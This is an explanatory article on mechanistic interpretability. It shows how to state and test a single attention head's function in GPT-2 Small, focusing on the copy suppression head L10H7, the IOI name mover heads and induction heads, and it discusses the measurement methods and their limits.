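# Stating and testing the function of a single attention head, with suppression heads as the main example

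## What an attention head computes and what counts as stating its function

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and an attention head is one of a transformer's small repeated parts. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Heads are the only parts of the network that carry information from one place in a text to another, which makes them a natural target for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in the field routinely assign a head a function, such as "copies names" or "continues repeated text".

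The value of such a description depends on what it rules out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points to recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. For a single head, this can mean that the description should predict numbers on held-out inputs, meaning text that nobody used to find or adjust the description. Making such predictions requires some vocabulary and a little linear algebra.

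### From text to logits

The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each position in the text and updates at every layer. Each layer applies its attention heads, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the residual stream and add their outputs back to it, so the final vector at a position is the sum of the starting value and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs at that position.

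An unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts that final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Every token has its own unembedding direction, the vector in $W_U$ that belongs to it. Adding a multiple of this direction to the residual stream raises the token's logit, and subtracting it lowers the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

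$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. Lowering one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against every other token by about 0.37, so a token with a probability of 50% drops to about 27%.

### The head equation

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote the head's calculation in a form that is equivalent to the usual one and much easier to take apart. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream vector at position $j$. The output of the head at a destination position $i$ is a weighted sum over source positions:

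$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_V$ compresses each source vector to a short "value" (64 numbers in GPT-2 Small), the attention weights $A_{ij}$ mix the values, and $W_O$ expands the mixture back to full length. The weights are never negative, and for each destination they sum to 1. They come from a comparison between a "query" computed at the destination and a "key" computed at each source:

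$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

Two matrix products determine what an attention head computes. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{T} W_K$, sets how strongly each destination attends to each source. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, sets what the head writes once it attends. Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model once, saving the attention weights, and holding them fixed, which makes the head's output a linear function of the source vectors.

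Multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry is how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. The diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit, so they should be large and positive for a head that copies the tokens it attends to and negative for a head that suppresses them.

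The split between the circuits also limits what a head can do. In small one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that made both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Such a head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because what it writes depends on the source word "keep" and not on which word attends to it. For heads in later layers, the token table is only an approximation, because the vector at a source position also holds the results of earlier layers.

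### Measuring what a head does

The logit lens is the quickest way to see a model's prediction partway through its layers. It applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state, as if that state were the final one, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the standard caution that the lens shows what information a state contains, but later layers may overwrite the leading token or rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) calls its top-ranked tokens in early layers hard to trust. The lens is comparatively reliable for a head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers.

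A head can influence the output in two ways. It can write along unembedding directions itself, or it can change what later components do. The direct effect is the part that reaches the logits without passing through any later component. To compute it, take the final residual stream vector $r$, subtract the head's output $c$, and compare the logits:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r - c)$$

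Layer normalisation (LN) is the main obstacle to a purely linear reading. Before each layer reads the residual stream, and again before the unembedding, the model subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned constant. Every step except the division is fixed and can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The standard deviation depends on every component that wrote to the vector, so removing one head changes the scale of all the others' contributions.

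The usual shortcut is to keep the standard deviation from the original run and treat it as a constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error by computing both the exact direct effect and the shortcut's estimate for every head in GPT-2 Small. They used the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The gap was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. The 49% figure is an average over 144 heads and does not give the error for any particular head, but it is large enough that a claim about effect size should rest on the exact subtraction or at least be checked against it.

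Mean ablation measures what the model loses without a head by replacing the head's output with its average over a reference dataset. Setting the output to zero would be simpler, but *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant offset. The choice of reference dataset matters because the average keeps whatever is the same in every example and removes only what varies. A head's measured effect is therefore always relative to some baseline.

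After an ablation there are two probability distributions over the next token, the original $\pi$ and the altered $\pi'$. KL divergence reduces the comparison to one number:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_t \pi_t \log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi'_t}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the earlier example, where one token's probability falls from 50% to 27% and the others rise in proportion, it is 0.12 with natural logarithms.

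### The IOI task and the name mover heads

Much of the evidence about heads in GPT-2 Small comes from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to" with "John", the name that is not the subject of the second clause. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

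To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on each sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output on the original sentence with its output on the copy, letting the change reach the logits through MLPs but not through other heads. This definition of direct effect is slightly wider than the one above, so figures from different papers do not always match. Replacing the output of L9H6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), L9H9 or L10H0 made the logit difference fall sharply. At the end of the sentence, these three heads attend mostly to the right name, with an average weight of 0.59, and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads.

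They then tested the copying separately from the attention. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Swapping out the output of two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, raised the logit difference instead of lowering it. These two heads passed the copying test 98% of the time when the sign of the OV circuit was reversed. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads.

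### What a functional statement has to contain

A precise statement of a head's function has five parts: the inputs it covers, the condition under which the head attends to a source, the direction and sign of what the head writes, the size of the effect, and a measure of error. A statement that omits any of these is hard to refute, because one can always dismiss a failed prediction as outside the scope or too small to matter. The table compares three descriptions of the name mover L9H9. The third is a sketch of a precise statement, where $A$ is the attention weight on a name and $c$ is a constant.

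| | Label: "copies names" | Qualitative rule | Rule that yields numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | open | IOI sentences | IOI sentences from listed templates |
| When it attends | open | at the last position, to the name that occurs once | a predicted weight $A$ for each name |
| Direction and sign | names, presumably upwards | raises the logit of the attended name | adds $c \times A$ to the logit of the attended name |
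| Size | open | open | $c$, fitted on one batch of sentences |
| Error | none | counterexamples | average gap between predicted and actual logit change on a second batch |

The qualitative rule is testable, since a single sentence in which the head attended to the wrong name would count against it. But a head that put a tenth of its attention on the right name and raised the logit by 0.05 would satisfy the rule as well as a head that decided the answer. Wang and colleagues' data provide part of what the third column requires. Across 500 samples, the attention weight on a name correlated with the head's output in that name's direction at more than 0.81. However, a correlation does not determine $c$, and it takes the attention weight as given. A rule that starts from the measured weight describes only the OV half of the head. To cover the other half, the rule has to predict the weight from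 the contents of the residual stream.

The most complete statement of this kind is in *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which describes L10H7 as lowering the logit of an earlier word that the model is about to repeat. They claim this for the model's whole training distribution, not just one task, and measure the error in KL divergence by replacing the head with its description. But they say they cannot explain precisely when the head acts or how strongly.

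### Induction heads as a short example

The label "induction head" is defined by properties that can be measured. After "Harry Potter … Harry", an induction head attends to "Potter" and raises its logit. This requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the token just before it, and the later one, the induction head, uses that information to find a position whose predecessor matches the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties, prefix matching and copying, on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. Prefix matching concerns the QK circuit, and copying concerns the OV circuit.

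The prefix-matching score uses a block of 25 random tokens repeated four times. It averages the attention from each token to the token that followed its earlier copy, which is the weight from position $i$ to position $i-24$. Read literally, Olsson and colleagues' description of the score picks out the token before the earlier copy. Their intention is clear only from their remark that the head attends to what "induction would suggest comes next". *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes the score correctly.

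For the copying score, they run the head on 25 random tokens, convert its output to logits, subtract the mean and discard the negative values. The score is the attended token's share of the remaining increase across all tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Elhage and colleagues had earlier used the eigenvalues of the OV table, which are mostly positive for a copying head. They warned, however, that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses the eigenvalue version, so "copying score" can mean either calculation.

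The scores also expose how much the label covers. Olsson and colleagues picked out three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters, all of which met their definition:

| Head | Copying | Prefix matching |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text literally | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translates between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When a French sentence follows its English original, the second head attends to the English word that corresponds to the next French word, often without directly raising the logit of the correct translation. The label "induction head" is true of this head but would predict little of this behavior.

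Some later work drops the head's effect on the output from the definition. The 2024 study of pattern matching argues that the prefix-matching score is enough, and finds that about 3% of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with some up to 0.98. But the score measures only attention, so a head that attended in the same way and then lowered the logit would pass too. The term "anti-induction" is also used in two ways. McDougall and colleagues use it for heads that push the output down, while *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) scores it only by attention from a token to its own earlier copy.

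### How labels go wrong

To label a head, researchers usually sort passages of text by how strongly the head acts, read the top few and name what they have in common. This method misses passages where the head acts weakly and passages where the supposed rule applies but the head does nothing. Elhelo and Geva (2024) add in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* that a head can behave differently on different inputs, so a sample from one task may miss some of its functions. In the IOI study, for example, induction heads did a different job from their usual one, signalling that a name had already occurred.

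A correct label can also come with a wrong description of what the head does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, explains the IOI circuit from memory. The answer correctly lists L10H7 as a negative name mover, but then describes it as a "subject suppressor" that lowers the subject's logit. In the sentence about John and Mary, the subject is "Mary", the wrong answer, so lowering its logit would help the model answer correctly. Wang and colleagues found that the head attends to "John", the right answer, and lowers that logit instead.

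## Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10, that regularly make the right answer to the IOI task less likely, although the model almost never gets the task wrong. This is surprising because training adjusts a language model to reduce its loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. One would therefore expect training to remove a head that regularly lowers that probability.

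### Heads that push against the right answer

These two negative name movers reverse copying too consistently for it to be noise, since an average head passes the same reversed-sign test only 12% of the time. Such heads are still easy to overlook if we judge a circuit only by how closely it matches the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues summarised their findings as a circuit, a set of heads that can do the task while every other head is mean-ablated. Their full circuit, which includes the negative name movers, fell 0.46 short of the model's logit difference of 3.56. A simpler circuit, without the negative name movers and several other heads, had a gap of 0.1.

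Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model to "hedge". If a model is choosing between two names, raising the probability of its favourite from 98% to 99.9% reduces the loss by about 0.02 when the favourite is right, but increases it by 3.0 when the favourite is wrong. The extra confidence lowers the average loss only if the model is right more than about 99.4% of the time, so a head that reduces confidence could be useful. This suggests why such a head might exist, but it doesn't explain what activates the head or predict what it will do on any particular sentence.

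Wang and colleagues also found that mean-ablating all three name movers together reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads compensated, and the negative name movers pushed less hard against the right answer, with L10H7 even pushing in its favour. They wrote that both the reason for this compensation and its mechanism were unclear.

### The mechanism in three steps

McDougall and colleagues found an explanation by looking at what L10H7 does on ordinary text. They call the behavior copy suppression and define it by three steps:

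1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text.
2. **Attention.** The head attends from the current position back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. **Suppression.** The head writes against the token's unembedding direction, which lowers its logit.

The main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and war", where the model has to predict the word after "and". The logit lens shows that by layer 10, the residual stream at "and" already favours "love". L10H7 attends from "and" to the earlier "love". Its OV circuit turns the vector at "love" into an output that points away from the unembedding direction of "love", and the head adds this output to the residual stream at "and". With L10H7 ablated, GPT-2 Small completes the phrase as "love and love".

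The head needs no information about "war" to lower the loss by suppressing "love". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would otherwise give "love" 40%, "war" 30% and everything else 30%. Lowering the logit of "love" by 1 cuts its probability to about 20%. The softmax redistributes the difference to the other tokens, so "war" rises to about 40% and the loss at this position falls from 1.20 to 0.91.

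McDougall and colleagues give three more examples from web text:

| Text so far | Word the head suppresses | Actual next word |
|---|---|---|
| "All's fair in love and" | love | war |
| "… Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" | Adobe | passwords |
| "… tourist area in Beijing. A university in" | Beijing | Northeastern |
| "… successfully stopped cocaine and" | cocaine | alcohol |

The suppressed word can be a reasonable guess. "A university in Beijing" is good English, and "Beijing" is likely to appear again in a text where it has already appeared. Copying from the text improves predictions on average, and the head reduces the loss in the cases where copying fails.

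L10H7 applies this policy in the IOI task, which explains the puzzle. Two of the name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, are one layer before L10H7. They write "John" into the residual stream at the end of the sentence, and because "John" already appears in the text, L10H7 attends back to it and lowers its logit. (The third name mover, L10H0, is in the same layer as L10H7, so it cannot trigger it.) The suppression is too weak to change the model's answer, but it still raises the loss. In the invented example, if the next word had been "love" after all, the same reduction of 1 would have raised the loss by 0.71. Training reduces the average loss over all text, so a head can raise the loss on every IOI sentence and still reduce the average.

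The definition also partly explains the odd result with the ablated name movers. Without them, the model predicts "John" less strongly before layer 10, so L10H7 has less to suppress. The change of sign follows less directly, because L10H7 would help the right answer only if it lowered the logit of the other name more than the logit of "John".

Under copy suppression, L10H7 lowers a word only if it is both in the text and among the model's current predictions. Simpler rules would predict different behavior. If the head lowered every word that had already occurred, it would suppress "fair" as much as "love". If it lowered only names, it would not suppress "cocaine". If it lowered whatever the model was most confident about, as the hedging idea might suggest, it would act on confident guesses that appear nowhere in the text. Because copy suppression depends on the model's current predictions,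 one cannot tell from the text alone where the head will act.

Later papers have applied the idea to other questions. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study, examines models whose learned facts conflict with the text in the prompt, and attributes the effect of the heads that promote factual answers to general copy suppression. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies heads that make models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters less likely to predict a repeated name. These heads help the models answer correctly because the repeated name is the wrong answer in the task studied.

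### Checking the definition on ordinary text

Four good examples are weak evidence, since a large dataset contains four examples of almost anything. McDougall and colleagues therefore mean-ablated L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open-source replication of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and looked for the completions (single next-token predictions) where the loss rose. They then sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect. This 5% accounts for half of the head's loss-reducing effect across the dataset, so the head reduces loss about 19 times as much per completion there as elsewhere.

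To count as copy suppression, a completion had to meet three conditions, one for each step of the definition:

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prior copying | The logit lens, applied just before L10H7, puts a token from the text among its top 10 predictions |
| Attention | That token is one of the two in the text to which L10H7 attends most |
| Suppression | That token is among the 10 whose logits L10H7 lowers most |

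80% of the sampled completions met all three.

The first condition is easy to satisfy, because common words such as "the" are often among the top 10 predictions and have usually appeared already, whether or not the model is copying anything. The third is much harder to satisfy. A token picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would be among the 10 most suppressed only once in 5,000 tries. The last two conditions provide most of the evidence, since they link the tokens the head attends to with the tokens it suppresses. McDougall and colleagues do not report how often other heads, or randomly chosen completions, would pass the same test, or how the 80% figure would change with stricter cut-offs.

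This method is clearly better than reading the top few passages and naming what they have in common, because it samples well beyond the most extreme cases and uses fixed numerical criteria to decide what counts. But the 80% is a share of completions, not of what the head does. It doesn't cover the other half of the head's benefit, which comes from the remaining 95% of completions.

The sample also contains only completions where the head helped. Elsewhere in the paper, McDougall and colleagues report that L10H7 harms almost as many completions as it helps. Frequent harm is also common among heads that aren't negative. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, and L9H5 is harmful on the majority even though it helps on average. Some of the harm from L10H7 presumably comes from copy suppression at the wrong moment, as in the IOI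 task, but the 80% figure doesn't measure how much. Measuring copy suppression over the whole distribution requires a different test, which replaces the head with its description. On that test, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

### The direct and indirect paths

In the third step, L10H7 lowers a logit. This describes the head's function well only if its output reaches the logits mostly unchanged. The layer 10 MLP, the layer 11 heads and MLP, and the final layer normalisation could all alter the output's effect. If later heads use the output as a signal, as they do with the output of the induction heads in the IOI task, a list of the tokens it directly promotes would not explain the head's function.

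McDougall and colleagues checked this by ablating the head along one route at a time. Let $c$ be the output of L10H7 and $\bar{c}$ its average over the dataset. Let $g(c)$ be the combined output of the components after the head, which depends on $c$ because they read it from the residual stream. If $r_0$ is everything else, the final residual stream vector is

$$r = r_0 + c + g(c)$$

Ablating the direct path means replacing $c$ with $\bar{c}$ in the sum while the later components still read the real output. For the indirect paths, $c$ stays in the sum and the later components read $\bar{c}$ instead.

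| What is ablated | Final vector | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $r_0 + c + g(c)$ | 0 |
| Indirect paths | $r_0 + c + g(\bar{c})$ | 0.0016 |
| Direct path | $r_0 + \bar{c} + g(c)$ | 0.0102 |

The direct path has about six times the effect of all the indirect paths together. Both figures are small next to the model's average loss of about 3.03, as expected for one head out of 144. A rise of 0.0102 in loss lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 1%. In a footnote, McDougall and colleagues put the direct effect of L10H7 above 0.05, about five times higher, and do not explain the difference. The comparison between paths comes from a single experiment, so it does not depend on which figure is right.

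About half of the small indirect effect also involves copy suppression. L11H10, the other negative head, is one layer later and also does copy suppression. Normally L10H7 has already suppressed the copied token by then, so L11H10 suppresses it less. When the experiment hides the output of L10H7 from the later layers, L11H10 suppresses the token again. McDougall and colleagues repeated the measurement but gave L11H10 the real output of L10H7, and the rise in loss fell from 0.0016 to 0.0008.

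They conclude from the path experiment that explaining the direct path would explain the head's main role, and that KL divergence is a reasonable measure of error because it tends to grow with the loss. The first conclusion justifies describing the head in terms of logits. Only layer normalisation separates the head's output from the unembedding along the direct path, so one can read off which tokens' logits the head raises or lowers.

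Both conclusions need some care. Average loss is a net figure, so a path that helped on half of all completions and hurt equally on the other half would show no rise in loss. The experiment therefore shows that most of the head's benefit comes through the direct path, but not necessarily that most of its influence does. Loss and KL divergence are also only loosely linked. Giving L11H10 the real output halved the rise in loss but barely changed the KL divergence, which McDougall and colleagues found surprising.

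### When the head acts, and how strongly

The three steps give the direction of the effect and the kind of situation in which to expect it. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge a gap over timing and strength, and it is still wide. The steps don't specify how strongly the earlier layers must predict "love" before the head responds, how its attention divides when two words from the text are both likely, or whether the logit of "love" should fall by 0.1 or by 2.

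The behavioural study cannot fill this gap because it only examines completions where the head had a large effect and checks whether copy suppression was present. Predicting when the head acts would require taking completions where the model is about to repeat a word and measuring how often the head responds. That rate could be low and still be compatible with the 80% figure. The 76.9% score covers the whole distribution, but it is computed using the real head's attention weights rather than predicted ones.

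## How the head subtracts unembedding directions from the output

In the last step of copy suppression, L10H7's OV circuit should lower the logit of the attended token. The OV circuit is the same matrix for every input, so one can check this for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on any text. The check covers only what the head writes once it attends to a token, not when it attends.

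### From an attended token to a change in logits

Suppose the head attends to a single source position with weight $A$, and the vector at that position holds information only about its own token, $s$. Call this vector $e_s$ and write $W_{OV}$ for the product $W_O W_V$. The head adds $A\,W_{OV}\,e_s$ to the residual stream at the destination. If $u_t$ is the unembedding direction of token $t$, then the logit of $t$ changes by

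$$\Delta z_t = A\; u_t \cdot W_{OV}\, e_s$$

McDougall and colleagues computed this product for every pair of tokens, leaving out the attention weight. The result is a variant of the token table of Elhage and colleagues:

$$M = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each column of $M$ corresponds to a source token and each row to an output token, and each entry is how much attending to that source raises or lowers that output token's logit. If the head wrote exactly $-c\,u_s$ for every source, with $c$ positive, each diagonal entry would be $-c\,|u_s|^2$, which is negative. The other entries would be $-c\,u_t \cdot u_s$, which is close to zero for tokens with unrelated directions.

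To show suppression, a diagonal entry must be low compared with the rest of its column, so McDougall and colleagues look at its rank there. A negative entry is not enough, because lowering every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rank also doesn't depend on the attention weight or layer normalisation, because both multiply the whole column by a positive number, which preserves its order. However, ranks don't measure the size of the effect, so a head could pass this test perfectly while changing every logit by less than a thousandth.

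### Why the first MLP's output stands in for the embedding

The original token table uses the embedding matrix $W_E$, but $M$ uses the output of the first MLP because GPT-2 Small has a single matrix for embedding and unembedding. The embedding of "love" is therefore also the direction that raises the logit of "love", and if it stayed in the residual stream, it would push the model to predict "love" immediately after "love". Earlier studies of GPT-2 Small found that later components often rely more on the first MLP's output than on the embedding to identify a token.

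McDougall and colleagues call this output the effective embedding. They compute it without attention, so it depends only on the token itself. To test whether the rest of the model still needs the original embedding, they subtracted $W_E$ from the residual stream just after the first MLP added its output. On the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 OpenWebText documents, the average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers do slightly better without the original embedding. Because the loss measures the whole model, this result makes the effective embedding a sensible choice but doesn't prove that L10H7 reads nothing else.

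Wang and colleagues also started after the first MLP in their copying test for name movers, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the same test to follow name movers through training. However, the vector in that test includes the original embedding, which $M$ leaves out.

### A toy model with three tokens

Consider a model with three tokens, "love", "war" and "fair", and a residual stream of only two numbers. Let the unembedding directions be $(1, 0)$ for "love", $(0, 1)$ for "war" and $(-1, -1)$ for "fair". The embeddings are the same vectors, and the first MLP swaps the two numbers, so the effective embedding of "love" is $(0, 1)$. The head's OV matrix swaps them back and reverses the sign:

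$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Attending to "love" then produces $(-1, 0)$, the exact opposite of its unembedding direction. Doing the same for the other two tokens gives the full matrix $M$:

| Effect on the logit of | Attending to "love" | Attending to "war" | Attending to "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| "war" | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| "fair" | 1 | 1 | −2 |

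Every diagonal entry is the lowest in its column. Now suppose that the residual stream at "and" is $(2, 1.5)$ before the head acts. The head puts 0.8 of its attention on "love" and the rest on the start of the text, where it writes nothing. It adds $(-0.8, 0)$, leaving $(1.2, 1.5)$. Ignoring layer normalisation, the predictions change as follows:

| | "love" | "war" | "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 2.0 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
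| Change | −0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Logit after | 1.2 | 1.5 | −2.7 |
| Probability before | 62% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Probability after | 42% | 57% | 0.9% |

"War" becomes the most likely word although its logit is unchanged. The logit for "fair" rises slightly because its unembedding direction points partly away from that of "love", so subtracting the "love" direction increases it.

The toy model also shows why the choice of embedding matters. Feeding the original embedding of "love", $(1, 0)$, through the same OV matrix gives $(0, -1)$. Attending to "love" would then suppress "war" and leave "love" unchanged, which is the opposite of what the head does.

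### Results across the vocabulary and on real text

For L10H7, the diagonal of $M$ is very low almost everywhere. McDougall and colleagues report two figures from the weights and one from real text:

| Tokens or pairs counted | Criterion for the attended token | Share that meet it | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token in the vocabulary | Among the 10 most negative entries in its column | 84.70% | 0.02% |
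| Every token in the vocabulary | In the lowest 5% of its column | 98.86% | 5% |
| Pairs in OpenWebText with attention above 10% | Among the 10 tokens whose logits fall most | 78.24% | 0.02% |

The 5% criterion is loose, since a token can meet it even if about 2,500 others rank lower. About 14% of the vocabulary meets this criterion but not the stricter one. When the head attends to one of these tokens, it suppresses that token more than most others, but it suppresses at least ten others even more.

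The paper imprecisely describes 84.70% as a share of the tokens that the head "attends to". The figure counts every vocabulary entry once, however rare it is and whether or not the head ever attends to it. For the real-text figure, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on a sample of OpenWebText and kept every pair of positions where the attention from destination to source was above 10%. They calculated the direct effect of what the head moved between the two positions, and ranked the source token among all tokens by how far its logit fell. This figure counts common tokens many times, and the source vectors include everything that earlier layers added.

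The check on real text is important because large entries in a matrix like $M$ can be irrelevant in practice. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, trained a one-layer transformer and examined the direct connections from its input tokens to its logits. The largest connection from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", as if to complete a word. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner, Wu and Batson attribute such connections to compression, because the model has to fit far more token pairs than its residual stream has dimensions, and some pairs end up linked by accident.

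For L10H7, the drop from 84.70% to 78.24% is small, so the pattern in the weights largely holds on text. But the 10% filter uses the head's own attention, and the ranking doesn't account for whether the suppressed token had any real chance of being predicted. The 78.24% figure supports the direction and sign of what the head writes but, like the ranks from the weights, doesn't measure the size of the effect.

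### Function words and other exceptions

The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are nearly all function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "as", "the", "in" and "to", but they also include "nevertheless" and the marker that separates documents. McDougall and colleagues note that function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than other tokens in GPT-2 Small. A logit is a dot product with the unembedding vector, so the same output from the head changes the logit of a token with a shorter vector less. That token is therefore less likely to be among the ten whose logits fall most.

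The head may also have less to suppress when the token is a function word. After "Beijing" appears in a text, another "Beijing" is more likely, but an "of" barely helps predict where the next "of" will come. If earlier layers don't copy function words from the text, a head that corrects bad copying doesn't need to suppress them.

The label "function words" fits the extreme cases better than the rest. McDougall and colleagues also drew ten tokens at random from a group of 3,724 that the head fails to suppress: "plainly", "utterly", "enhance", "obtaining", "entire", "Before", "eering", ".)", "holding" and "unnamed". They describe many of the group as connectives, but only "Before" clearly fits that description in this sample. They don't state the cut-off that defines the group. They must have used a looser one than the ten-token criterion, because the group makes up 7.41% of the vocabulary,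 whereas that criterion leaves out 15.30%, or about 7,700 tokens.

The rule that the head "lowers the logit of whatever it attends to" should hold for names and most nouns, but it may not hold for words like "the" or "of", so a statement of the head's function has to specify which inputs it covers. These words are a tiny part of the vocabulary but a large part of any English text, so the fraction of vocabulary tokens that are exceptions understates how often exceptions could come up.

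### Related word forms

In 42.00% of the source and destination pairs, the source token is among the ten tokens that L10H7 suppresses most but is not the most suppressed. McDougall and colleagues inspected these cases and found that the most suppressed token was usually another form of the same word. They wrote rules for what counts as related: a difference in capitalisation, a leading space, singular or plural, a shared root (as in "drive" and "driving"), or a different division into tokens. In 90% of these cases, the rules counted the most suppressed token as related to the source token.

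In a text about America's private "prisons", for example, the head suppresses "prison" where the next token is a dash. In a recipe that begins with "Wrap", it suppresses "wrapping" where the text continues with "sealing". GPT-2 has a single token for "Berkeley" with a space in front, but splits the word into "Ber" and "keley" when there is no space. When L10H7 attends to "keley", it suppresses the whole word.

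If the 42.00% and the 78.24% refer to the same set of pairs, as they appear to, one can work out how often each outcome occurs:

| Token whose logit falls most | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The source token | 36% |
| A related form, with the source also in the top ten | 38% |
| An unrelated token, with the source also in the top ten | 4% |
| Any token, with the source outside the top ten | 22% |

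The strictest version of the rule, that the attended token falls more than any other, would hold in only 36% of cases. Allowing related forms of the token raises this to at least 74%.

A simple explanation would be that related words have similar unembedding directions, so that subtracting one also subtracts part of the other. The average cosine similarity between the source and the related token at the top was 0.520, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. This overlap is too small to account for the ranking. If the head wrote exactly $-c\,u_s$, a related token $t$ could fall further than the source only if

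$$|u_t|\cos\theta > |u_s|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. At a cosine of 0.520, the related token's vector would have to be more than 1.9 times as long as the source's. Some pairs may meet this condition, but it is unlikely to be typical of "prison" and "prisons". McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanies the paper, likewise conclude that the head suppresses related words more than their similarity would suggest.

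The head's size may be part of the reason. Its output passes through only 64 numbers, so it can write to at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions and cannot subtract every token's exact direction. Two tokens' directions that overlap by half in the full space may be much closer in the dimensions the head can write to. Nobody appears to have measured this for L10H7. Elhage and colleagues found a similar spread in the copying heads of one-layer models, where attending to a token raised its logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens.

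McDougall and colleagues call the behavior semantic copy suppression. The name is broader than the evidence, because their rules cover spelling, grammar and tokenisation but not synonyms, such as "jail" for "prison". They also wrote the rules after looking at the cases the rules explain and report no second sample, so the 90% figure could be lower on held-out text.

The finding changes what a precise statement of the function should say. The simple version has the head write a multiple of one direction:

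$$h \approx -A\,c\,u_s$$

The revised version replaces this direction with a small set, $F(s)$, that contains the source token and its related forms:

$$h \approx -A \sum_{t \in F(s)} c_{t}\, u_t$$

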